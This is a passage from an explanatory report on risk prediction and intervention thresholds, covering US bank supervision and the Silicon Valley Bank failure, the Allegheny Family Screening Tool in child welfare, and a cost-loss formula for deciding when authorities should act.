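Prompt corrective action is meant to constrain supervisors as much as banks, because it removes the option of waiting in the hope that a troubled bank recovers. As a forecast, it gives few false alarms but comes very late. According to Correia and colleagues, regulators used it against about 25 percent of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 and almost none of those that survived. Within a year of failure, only about a fifth of failing banks were critically undercapitalized, and 17 percent still counted as well capitalized. In the last quarter before failure, more than 40 percent were still not critically undercapitalized.

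Capital falls late partly because banks decide when to admit that a loan has gone bad. In the quarter after an examination, 30 percent of banks in their last year before failure lowered the capital they had previously reported, compared with 7 percent of all banks. Over the five years before failure, the average failing bank's capital fell by about 9 percent of its assets, and about 4 points of that came from such corrections. Some banks first reported capital just above the 2 percent line, then fell below it when they corrected their figures. An examiner who makes a bank recognize its losses is therefore also deciding whether the legal trigger applies.

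Supervisors can act before a bank fails. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had already faced a public enforcement action by a federal agency, usually a cease-and-desist order or a written agreement. But 35 percent of the surviving banks had also faced one at some point, so an enforcement action is a much weaker sign of failure than the first figure suggests.

### What stricter examiners did in the 2008 crisis

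These records make it hard to tell whether supervision does any good, because supervisors spend most of their time on the worst banks. A simple comparison would make examiners look dangerous, just as comparing patients with people at home would make hospitals look dangerous. Correia and colleagues used an accident of scheduling to avoid this problem.

Many small state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that federal examiners are tougher, downgrading the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some of these banks were due for a federal examination next and others for a state one, depending on whose turn it was. The two groups had been equally healthy before the crisis, with almost identical ratings (1.58 on average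 in both) and capital (about 11 percent of assets).

The economists used the rotation to predict which banks would face a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman's failure, then compared what happened to about 3,600 banks through 2013. Using the schedule rather than the actual visits removes the effect of federal examiners choosing to visit banks already in trouble. The early examinations left a gap in ratings between the groups that did not close until 2014, because examiners were short of time and concentrated on banks already marked as weak.

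| Outcome, 2008–2013 | Average | Effect of strict supervision early in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | 9.5 points higher |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 points higher |
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Time from Lehman's failure to closure, for banks that failed | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| Cost to the insurance fund, as a share of the failed bank's assets | 22% | 9.2 points lower |
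| Growth in lending | 14% | 5.8 points lower |

Strict supervision nearly doubled the chance that a bank would fail, meaning that regulators would decide to close it. Strict examiners found losses that lenient ones let pass, and regulators then closed banks that would otherwise have stayed open. The effect on failure was about twice as large (4.3 points against 2.1) at banks in areas where house prices had dropped most, which is where one would expect the most hidden losses.

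Banks under strict supervision also paid out less in dividends over the five years, by an amount equal to 1.4 percent of their pre-crisis assets. They did not sell more new shares, so the extra capital came from dividends that existing owners did not receive.

The downside was that the banks lent less. Some of the loans they didn't make would probably have been bad ones, such as new loans to help struggling customers keep up payments on old ones. But business lending also shrank, even though business loans defaulted less than property loans. The banks also cut branches by about 3 percent and staff by about 2 percent. By the end of 2018, the difference in lending had disappeared.

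The estimates for timing and cost are much less certain than the one for failure because they rest on 116 failed banks. The conventional margin of error for how much sooner banks close runs from about 70 to 800 days, and the one for the insurance fund's saving just includes zero. The two groups of failed banks also differ because strict examiners close some banks that lenient ones would have spared, and those banks are healthier and cheaper to wind up. Correia and colleagues calculate that closing banks sooner accounts for at most about a third of the saving.

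This is good evidence for closing insolvent banks quickly, but much weaker evidence for acting on a forecast years ahead. The strict examiners of 2008 and 2009 were uncovering losses that banks had already suffered, and the study does not show what would have happened if they had restrained fast-growing lenders in 2005. Nearly all the banks were small, none had more than $10 billion in assets before the crisis, and most had lost money on bad loans. The economists decline to say whether supervisors closed too many banks or too few.

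Two 2020 studies looked at banks that were not yet in trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that banks that got more attention from supervisors held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Kandrac and Schlusche found that supervisory attention can reduce risk-taking and the chance of failure. These results are probably the best support for acting early, though the action in both cases was attention, one of the mildest steps a supervisor can take.

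### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, got into trouble when interest rates rose in 2022 and the long-term bonds it had bought with much of its depositors' money lost value. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. According to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities on March 8, 2023. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, and regulators closed it on March 10.

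Examiners had long known about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and had documented many of them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Yet its CAMELS rating was still 2, a grade associated with almost no chance of failure within three years. The formal forecast was wrong, even though the examiners' files contained the information for a better one. Prompt corrective action did not help either, because the official capital ratios left out the fall in the value of the bank's bonds and so classed it as well capitalized.

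Most accounts agree that supervisors were too slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank, but they disagree about why. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the first inquiry in April 2023 and wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". He blamed the bank's managers first, then the Federal Reserve's own policy, including a 2019 rule that eased requirements for banks of this size under a law passed the year before, and a change in supervisory policy that had made staff less assertive.

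Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected in a June 2023 speech that the review was one board member's work, that staff had produced it in a hurry from a limited number of unattributed interviews, and that her colleagues had no chance to contribute (Federal Reserve, 2023). She later took over Barr's job and commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported that some policy analysts doubted the firm's independence and that several former Federal Reserve employees had refused to talk to it.

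Bowman announced Starling's first findings in London on September 18, 2026. Starling traced the delay to a long-standing fear of making mistakes. According to Once, examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling also concluded that neither the looser rules nor Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision when the Federal Reserve adopted them, had caused the delay. Bowman pointed out that Quarles had left the post in October 2021, before the bank's weaknesses became most apparent.

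That argument about dates is not very strong. A rule stays in force after the official who wrote it leaves, and staff keep the habits they learned under him. In a June 2026 letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), critics argue that Barr's review had already confirmed that an earlier push to change supervisory culture had an effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the September findings "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history" that would lead to more deregulation.

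The two explanations are also more compatible than either side admits. If senior officials ask for more proof before staff may criticize a bank, criticizing one becomes riskier for an examiner, and a cautious culture would likely follow. Starling's evidence might help separate the two causes, but the Federal Reserve has not released the full report. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the first findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews. For now, the claim that the looser rules played no part rests largely on Bowman's summary.

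Bowman has used the findings to support her changes to supervision. Examination teams must now send the heads of supervision a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. She has also cut the division that oversees supervision by about 30 percent, and the Federal Reserve says examiners will have more freedom to respond to serious weaknesses. The monthly report seems a sensible answer to the problem Starling described, since examiners can raise a doubt without having to be right. It depends, though, on examiners admitting their doubts. But the Federal Reserve's new guidance, like the other two regulators' 2026 rule, makes it harder to issue a formal demand.

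### Making supervisors explain inaction

Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford and one of the economists who compared federal and state examiners, argues that examiners delay because they have more to lose by acting wrongly than by waiting. A bank that faces an unnecessary order will complain, and everyone will know which examiner proposed it. If the examiner waits and the bank survives, nobody notices, and if it fails, the whole agency shares the blame. This is close to Starling's finding of a cautious culture, but it implies that the remedy is to change the penalties examiners face rather than their attitudes.

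Seru proposes to do this with AI. Software would flag banks that look vulnerable, and supervisors who did not act on a flag would have to explain why. They would keep the power to decide, but if the bank failed, someone could later check their reasons for not acting. Unlike Bowman's monthly report, the flags would not depend on an examiner choosing to raise a doubt.

The precision figures give a rough idea of the workload. In a system of 5,000 banks, a model as good as the CAMELS ratings, with a cutoff set to catch three quarters of the failures within a year, would flag about 11 banks that were going to fail and up to 50 that were not. Supervisors could manage about 60 explanations. Flags four or five years ahead would require about 45 explanations for every bank that went on to fail in that period, and supervisors would soon reuse the same text in each one.

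A worse risk is that examiners would issue formal findings because doing so is less embarrassing than giving an explanation. Silicon Valley Bank already had 31 findings, but no one turned them into a lower rating and an order to reduce the risk. A duty to explain would probably do more good if it applied when examiners fail to escalate, for instance when a bank has left serious findings open for a year and its rating has not changed.

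The software also might not have flagged Silicon Valley Bank. A model learns from past failures, and most US bank failures since 2000 came from bad loans, so a model trained on them would have had few examples of banks that failed because interest rates rose. Banks report the market value of their securities every quarter, and by Starling's account Silicon Valley Bank's unrecognized losses had grown larger than its capital. A simple ratio rule comparing those losses with capital would have flagged the bank without AI, and a supervisor would then have had to explain why it was still rated 2.

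## Risk scores for families reported to child welfare agencies

Harm to children often goes unrecorded, so child welfare agencies have no outcome to forecast that is as clear as a bank's closing date. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, instead predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home. Since August 2016, its child welfare office has used these predictions, called Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) scores, to help decide which reports to investigate.

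The county began looking for such a tool in 2014 with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the contract went to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology that included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California. Both have since published research on the tool's effects.

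### One call to the hotline

Suppose a teacher reports that a six-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. State staff first sort the report. If it alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, the county must investigate. Most reports instead allege neglect or some other risk, and the county decides whether to investigate them. These made up 85 percent of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), and the score is used only for them.

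A county screener checks the details with the teacher, lists everyone in the household and looks them up in a county database that links records from 21 sources. Before 2016, screeners could already read these records, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not confirm that anyone had read them. Screeners also have little time, since the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

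The screener then runs the AFST. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the measurements used in the tool's second version. They come from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records, and from the allegations in the new report. They include the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent spent in the county jail over the past three years, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, paid for the birth. The measurements do not include race. Screeners now use a third version, which dates from July 2019 and draws on similar records.

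The second version is a logistic regression with an extra step called LASSO. The computer chooses the weights b₁, b₂ and so on to make this sum as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The second term penalizes every weight, so a measurement that adds little to the prediction ends up with a weight of zero. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The procedure kept 126 of the 451 candidate measurements.

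For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The developers ranked these probabilities and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means the child's predicted risk is in the top 5 percent. In the test data, about 55 percent of the reports with a score of 20 led to a placement within two years.

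The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so larger families have more chances of a high score. This probably helps explain why scores of 18 to 20 flagged 24 percent of reports under the second version, although those scores cover only the top 15 percent of children.

What happens next depends on the score and the children's ages. The current rules date from October 2019.

| Highest score and ages | What the screener sees | Default | Who can depart from it |
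|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" notice without a number | Investigate | A supervisor, who must approve the exception |
| 1–12, with every child aged 7 or older | A "low-risk protocol" notice without a number | Do not investigate | Screening staff, without special approval |
| Anything else | The number | None | The screener recommends and a supervisor decides |

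If the six-year-old scores 9 but a 14-year-old brother who was once in foster care scores 18, the screener gets the high-risk notice. The supervisor may still decide that the family needs a food bank rather than an investigation. If the supervisor chooses an investigation, an investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence whether they open a case or seek a removal.

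Supervisors often used their discretion in the early years. From December 2016 to November 2018, the county investigated only 61 percent of reports with a "mandatory" score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). An older county web page, titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that the county must investigate such reports.

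### Foster care as a stand-in for harm

The main weakness of the AFST is that its target is removal from the home. A judge signs the removal order, but the agency asks for it, so the model predicts what the agency will do. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge this concern but say that true rates of maltreatment are very hard, perhaps impossible, to measure. The county is less careful on its website, where it describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years.

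Serious harm to a child can go undiscovered, and children can enter foster care from homes that were safe enough. If caseworkers removed children from poor families more readily than from richer families with the same problems, a model trained on their decisions will treat signs of poverty as signs of danger. The developers had data on 82,211 cases of a child named in a report, but they could train the model only on the 45,801 that the county had investigated, so it had no information about what an investigation would have found in the others.

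A similar tool in Colorado, trained on about 500,000 past cases, also predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. That involvement may well reflect real danger, but it also depends on whether neighbors or teachers were inclined to call. An investigation prompted by a high score can also lead to the removal that the score predicted.

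The first version also predicted whether someone would report the same child again, a worse target that the developers later dropped. Parents in custody disputes often report each other repeatedly, which produced high scores in cases without serious abuse. Black children were also more overrepresented in reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to give them higher scores.

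The tool predicts placement with moderate accuracy. The second version had an AUC of 0.76 on reports the developers had kept out of training. Two methods that combine many decision trees were more complex but no more accurate, so the developers chose LASSO, which is easier to maintain. A plain logistic regression reached only 0.64. The first version's published AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 was too high because siblings could be split between the training and test data. The New York deficit study had the same kind of flaw. Grimon and Mills give a lower figure for Allegheny, 0.72, from a 2019 internal county report.

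In the test data, the county's high-risk rule flagged about 24 percent of reports and identified a little over half of those that led to a placement. The rule's precision, the share of flagged reports that led to a placement, was 47.6 percent in the developers' results table but about 43 percent in their text. Examiners' ratings of banks a year before failure had a far lower precision, about 18 percent, largely because bank failures are much rarer than placements. About one in five investigated reports led to a placement within two years, so flagged reports had a little more than double the average risk.

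Vaithianathan and colleagues also checked the scores against hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. Compared with other reported children, those in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury and 1.46 times the odds of one for an abusive injury. The developers used cancer as a control, because abuse does not cause it, and found no clear link between cancer and the scores overall. They concluded that the tool identifies children at risk only of abuse-related injuries.

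The paper's figures do not fully support that conclusion. Among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high for those in high-risk reports, a statistically significant difference and slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. Part of the link between scores and injuries may therefore come from something other than abuse, such as differences in families' health or use of the hospital. The scores were also less informative about Black children, for whom the odds of an injury visit were 1.41 times as high in high-risk reports, compared with 1.89 for others.

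Each extra point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, or about 1.4 more per 1,000 at a score of 20 than at a score of 1. The score therefore gives some information about the worst outcomes, but these are very rare even among the highest-scoring children.

*AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that screeners look at a child's immediate safety, while the AFST forecasts placement over two years. The paper also contrasts the AFST with Hello Baby, another Allegheny model, which identifies families with newborns who might benefit from extra help. Hello Baby needs only moderate accuracy to be useful, since a false alarm means offering help to a family that could have managed without it.

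### What changed after the county adopted the score

The county paid for the first two evaluations of the tool's effects, both led by Stanford University researchers. It chose not to run a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported after full adoption. It estimated the trend in each outcome before the county introduced the tool and checked whether later figures departed from that trend.

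After the county adopted the AFST, investigations more often resulted in an open case or, if no case was opened, were followed by a new report within 60 days. This suggests that screeners had become better at choosing which reports to investigate, since the investigators had not seen the scores. The improvement faded over time, and faster for Black children than for white children. Children whose reports the county dismissed became slightly more likely to be reported again soon afterwards, and the increase was mostly among those aged four to six. The county had stopped requiring a home visit for that age group when it adopted the AFST, so the tool may not have caused the increase, and the evaluation measured the combined effect of both changes. It found no improvement in consistency between screeners, though only 11 of them had handled enough calls in both periods to compare.

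The second evaluation covered the newer model and followed children for six months. The county's September 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that screeners became less likely to investigate low-risk reports and much more likely to investigate high-risk ones. Investigated families were 20 percent less likely to have a case opened than before. But that rate also fell by 18 percent for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score, so the tool probably did not cause much of the change.

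Removals after an investigation also fell, and the estimated gap in removals between Black and white children disappeared, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant. The racial gap in investigations narrowed by 32 percent, which was not significant either. Only the gap in case openings narrowed significantly, by 92 percent. Most of the later period, October 2019 to March 2021, fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The evaluators adjusted for changes in the mix of cases but could not be certain they had removed the pandemic's effects.

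The most detailed study is the 2026 paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. Two of the three helped build the AFST, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company, all of which they disclose. Rittenhouse had support from an ethics institute at the University of California San Diego. The three analyzed 79,725 reports made from 2010 to September 2019 and compared how outcomes for Black and white children changed after August 2016.

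Before the tool, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Adopting the tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. The gap fell most among high-scoring reports, by about two thirds. The gap across all reports later grew again, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. This suggests that the default to investigate, which limits screeners' discretion, caused much of the reduction.

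Using abuse reports as a comparison group, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent. This estimate is fairly uncertain and not statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level. A simpler comparison without the abuse reports gives a similar and more precise figure. In its 2024 paper, the county cites a 73 percent reduction, a figure from an earlier draft of the study that measured removals only among investigated reports.

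The researchers then asked whether screening had become more accurate. The table shows their results as shares of all reports the county was free to dismiss.

| Outcome | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a removal followed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no removal followed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
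| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All of these error rates fell. But at the highest scores, more investigations ended without a removal than before, because the default led to more investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this drawback, since an investigation can lead to useful services even when no removal follows. That judgment depends on how much an unnecessary investigation harms a family, which they had no data on. Their measure of a miss also relies on removals, so it assumes that the agency removes only children who have been mistreated. They concede that this is not always true but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often the agency makes this mistake.

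### The critics and the county's replies

The best-known criticism of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argued in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* that it profiles the poor. Parents with money can pay for a private therapist or drug clinic without creating a county record, while parents who use public services build up records that can raise their scores. The county replied that it had invited her into the agency and that her account contained many inaccuracies.

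The second version of the model dropped records of welfare payments and food assistance because, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the county's data had changed and no longer matched the data behind the first version. It still used signs of low income, including the poverty rate and, from birth records that the first version had not used, whether Medicaid paid for the birth. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty itself raises the risk of maltreatment, so a model that ignored it could miss children in danger. The same evidence suggests that some of these families need money more than an investigation.

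Liu and colleagues summarize a 2023 analysis by researchers including staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organization. According to their summary, the analysis treats seemingly technical decisions about which data to use as value judgments that other people might reasonably dispute, even when those decisions improve accuracy. For example, the second version of the tool counted whether an alleged perpetrator had ever been in the county jail, and a person who has been there can never change that. Liu and colleagues also mention reports of legal scrutiny over the tool's use of information about disability.

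Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that screeners reduced the racial disparity in the AFST's recommendations. If the county had followed the scores alone, Black children would have been 20 percentage points more likely than white children to be investigated. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the 20-point figure describes a policy nobody proposed, because the county never meant the AFST to work without people.

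The two findings are compatible. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare screeners who have the tool with screeners who do not, while Cheng and colleagues compare the tool alone with the tool and screeners together. The data cover different periods, but together the findings suggest that the racial gap is widest with the tool alone, smaller with screeners alone and smallest with both. If so, a county that discouraged overrides to make decisions more consistent could widen the gap again. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results also suggest that the tool narrowed the gap partly by adding investigations of high-risk white families.

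Screeners can correct a score only if they have some independent view of the case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. This is reassuring, but the fault affected few cases, and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. But in interviews for a 2022 study that the county summarizes, screeners did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different details to learn how it behaved. Some also felt pressure to follow it.

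Families had less say than screeners. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Most responses were negative. Participants saw the models as an extension of surveillance and said the money would do more good if families received it. The county replies that many of these concerns do not appear justified and that the groups had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair answer to the charge that the tool makes disparities worse, but it does not address a family's objection to the county combining its jail, health and birth records.

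### Agencies that gave up, and new federal money

Several agencies have dropped such tools, for different reasons. Illinois stopped using a commercial product in 2017 after its predictions proved unreliable. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the software had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury, but had given little warning of several deaths that did occur. If those probabilities were accurate, about 3,700 of the children would have died or been seriously injured.

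Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Oregon halted its tool over concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and that California abandoned its plans partly over concerns about racial equity. California's experimental model had predicted better than the checklist its caseworkers used. Among the 7 percent of children each method rated riskiest, 75 percent of the model's group later entered foster care, compared with 50 percent of the checklist's. Giving up the more accurate forecast was reasonable if officials doubted that foster care placement was the right thing to predict. But the checklist has flaws too, and dropping a model does not remove the bias of the people who decide without it.

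According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ACLU survey in 2021 found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado have adopted tools similar to the AFST. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties and found that agencies that adopted such tools confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among high-risk children. These findings are consistent with the Allegheny results, but a confirmation is again a decision by the agency.

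In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds child welfare, offered states $6 million to pilot predictive tools like those counties have used. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) argues that the tools can keep low-risk families out of the system and bring help to high-risk children sooner. It also connects the program to the agency's goal of having one foster home for every child in care.

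The *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) provide about ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, and applications closed on July 13. The three-year projects are expected to start on September 30. Recipients must explain how they will recalibrate their models over time, evaluate their thresholds and let staff override the results. They must also involve families in design and oversight.

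The results could be harder to judge because one condition bars recipients, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on activities related to diversity, equity and inclusion, including research. It is unclear whether this would cover studies of racial gaps, so a cautious agency might avoid them. The Allegheny evaluations have examined these gaps more closely than almost anything else.

### Injuries to children

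Two studies measure harm in a way that does not depend on the agency's own decisions, and both have encouraging results. In one, Grimon and Mills randomized whether screening staff in Larimer County, Colorado, could see the risk score, which gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The tool gave staff only a score, without a default decision. The findings suggest that the score let staff pay more attention to other important details of the allegations, so a score may help even if its target is flawed. But only about 4 percent of the children involved with child protection in the county are Black, so the trial is weaker evidence about places like Pittsburgh.

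The second study, *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025), compared children whose risk scores were just above the threshold for a default investigation with children just below it. Those just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the report. Injuries might only seem to fall because parents under investigation avoid taking an injured child to a doctor, but the increase in preventive care counts against that explanation. The same kind of comparison could show whether New York's fiscal stress labels work.

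The benefit seems to come from the investigation itself rather than from removing the child. This supports a relatively mild response to a high score, at least for children near the threshold. These findings do not show whether investigating a family with a much lower score would help, or whether the improvement lasts beyond two months. The investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail. The researchers think this is because investigators uncover crimes in the home, but some of the children also lost a parent for a time, which injury counts do not measure.

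## How likely failure must be before an authority acts

Investigating families can be worthwhile even if most of them would have been fine without it. Few people would accept the same odds for putting children in foster care. The two steps differ in the burdens they impose and the harm they prevent, and a short calculation from those amounts gives the minimum probability of harm that justifies each step.

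### When acting pays

Call the probability of failure p and the loss if it happens L. Acting costs C and averts a share e of the loss. An authority that does nothing loses pL on average. One that acts pays C for certain and still faces the rest of the expected loss, p(1 − e)L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

or, after rearranging,

p > C / (eL)

Suppose a small bank's failure would cost $40 million. The numbers in this example are invented, but that loss is roughly what the insurance fund paid on average for a failed bank with $180 million in assets after the 2008 crisis. An examination costs $50,000 and prevents 10 percent of the loss, perhaps because the bank stops making its worst loans. Closing the bank early costs $10 million, mainly the lost value of a business that might have recovered, and prevents half of the loss.

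| | Examination | Early closure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting, C | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Share of the loss averted, e | 10% | 50% |
| Loss averted if the bank was going to fail, eL | $4 million | $20 million |
| Threshold, C / (eL) | 1.25% | 50% |
| Most banks worth acting on for each one that would have failed | 80 | 2 |

If the risk of failure is above the threshold for an action, that action is better than doing nothing, but not necessarily better than the alternatives. At a 55 percent risk of failure, closing the bank gains $1 million on average, but examining it gains $2.15 million. If the supervisor has to pick one, closing is better only when the risk is above about 62 percent.

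The formula also counts the full $10 million cost for every closure. Closing a bank that would have failed anyway destroys little of value, so most of the cost comes from closing banks that would have survived. Counting C only for those banks changes the condition to p > C / (C + eL) and lowers the threshold for closure from 50 to 33 percent.

The hardest number to estimate is e, the share of the loss that acting early averts. In Correia and colleagues' study, strict supervision cut the insurance fund's costs by some 40 percent, and closing banks sooner explained at most a third of that saving. If early closure averts only 14 percent of the loss, it saves $5.6 million in the example and costs $10 million. Under the first formula it is then never worthwhile, even when failure is certain, while under the second it is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 64 percent. A supervisor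 who knows the exact probability of failure can still get the decision badly wrong by overestimating e.

### Rare failures make most flags wrong

When failures are rare, false alarms limit what a flag can justify. At a failure rate of 0.29 percent a year, about 13 of 4,500 banks fail annually. Suppose a model flags 225 banks and catches 12 of the 13. It misses one failure and wrongly flags fewer than 5 percent of the sound banks, but its precision, the share of flagged banks that fail, is only 12 / 225, or about 5 percent. The model's counts are invented, but a cutoff based on examiners' ratings does about as well.

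A failure probability of about 5.3 percent is enough to justify an examination, for which the threshold is 1.25 percent. Examining all 225 banks costs $11.25 million and averts $48 million of losses. The same probability is far too low to justify closure, because closing all 225 would cost $2.25 billion and avert $240 million.

The model catches 12 failures but wrongly flags 213 sound banks. To reach 50 percent precision with the same 12 failures caught, it could wrongly flag no more than 12. The combined model that Correia and colleagues tested reached 50 percent precision only when it caught about a tenth of failures, which would be one bank a year in this system.

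A list of flagged banks can have high average precision and still include banks that aren't worth examining. Suppose the supervisor doubles the list to 450 banks and catches the thirteenth failure. Precision is now 2.9 percent, still well above the 1.25 percent that an examination needs. But the 225 extra examinations cost $11.25 million, find one failing bank, and avert $4 million. The threshold applies to the riskiest bank not yet examined, so an agency that reports only the precision of its whole list cannot tell whether it has examined too many.

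Acting in stages avoids much of the problem. If the 225 examinations identify 15 banks in serious trouble, 10 of which would fail, precision within that group is 67 percent, and closure starts to make sense. Precision rises because the examiners add information that the model didn't have, a benefit of examinations that the 10 percent figure leaves out. This is also a reason to be wary of any system that goes straight from a score to a severe step.

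### Who pays for acting and who pays for waiting

The formula adds up costs as if one person paid all of them. When a bank regulator acts, the bank pays most of the cost. The OCC's analysis of the 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, says that a bank answering a matter requiring attention (MRA) or an enforcement order may spend money on consultants (at $300 to $1,200 an hour for top-tier firms), staff time, training, board meetings and sometimes new computer systems. If the bank fails, its owners bear the first losses, but losses beyond what they have invested fall on the insurance fund, on depositors above the insurance limit and on borrowers who lose their lender.

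A bank left to judge for itself will therefore set its threshold too high. Suppose the owners would lose $10 million of the $40 million and had to pay for the $50,000 examination. The examination would be worth paying for only if the risk of failure exceeded 5 percent, four times the threshold when everyone's losses are counted. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, describes the rule as putting more of the responsibility for managing downside risk on banks. This makes sense for losses the owners would bear, but much less sense for losses that would fall on other people.

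The OCC expects the rule to save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year because examiners will issue fewer MRAs. It accepts that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of problems and, in extreme cases, lead to failures, but it doesn't estimate what this would cost. It considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most serious risks, and it may be right. But by the invented figures above, three additional failures of small banks each year would cost more than the rule saves, and one large failure could cost far more.

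In child welfare, an investigation burdens the family, while failing to investigate when one is needed mostly harms the child. Few people would put either harm in dollars, but officials who set a threshold for investigating are choosing how to weigh them, even if they find the ratio hard to state. By the second formula, an agency that investigates at a 20 percent risk treats the harm it averts as four times as bad as a needless investigation. At 5 percent, it treats that harm as 19 times as bad. The harms of putting a city under state control include residents' loss of a say in their own government, which no budget records.

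### The bar in the 2026 rule

US banking law sets its thresholds in words. Under the 2026 OCC and FDIC rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it is imprudent and has caused or is likely to cause material harm.

The rule requires imprudence, whereas the cost-loss formula takes no account of fault. Suppose a carefully run bank has a 60 percent chance of failing because the largest employer in its town is closing. The formula would justify almost any low-cost step. Under the rule, the agencies cannot issue an enforcement order for an unsafe practice, or an MRA, on that forecast alone. They can visit more often, offer informal observations and consider the bank's condition when setting its rating, and the capital triggers of prompt corrective action still apply.

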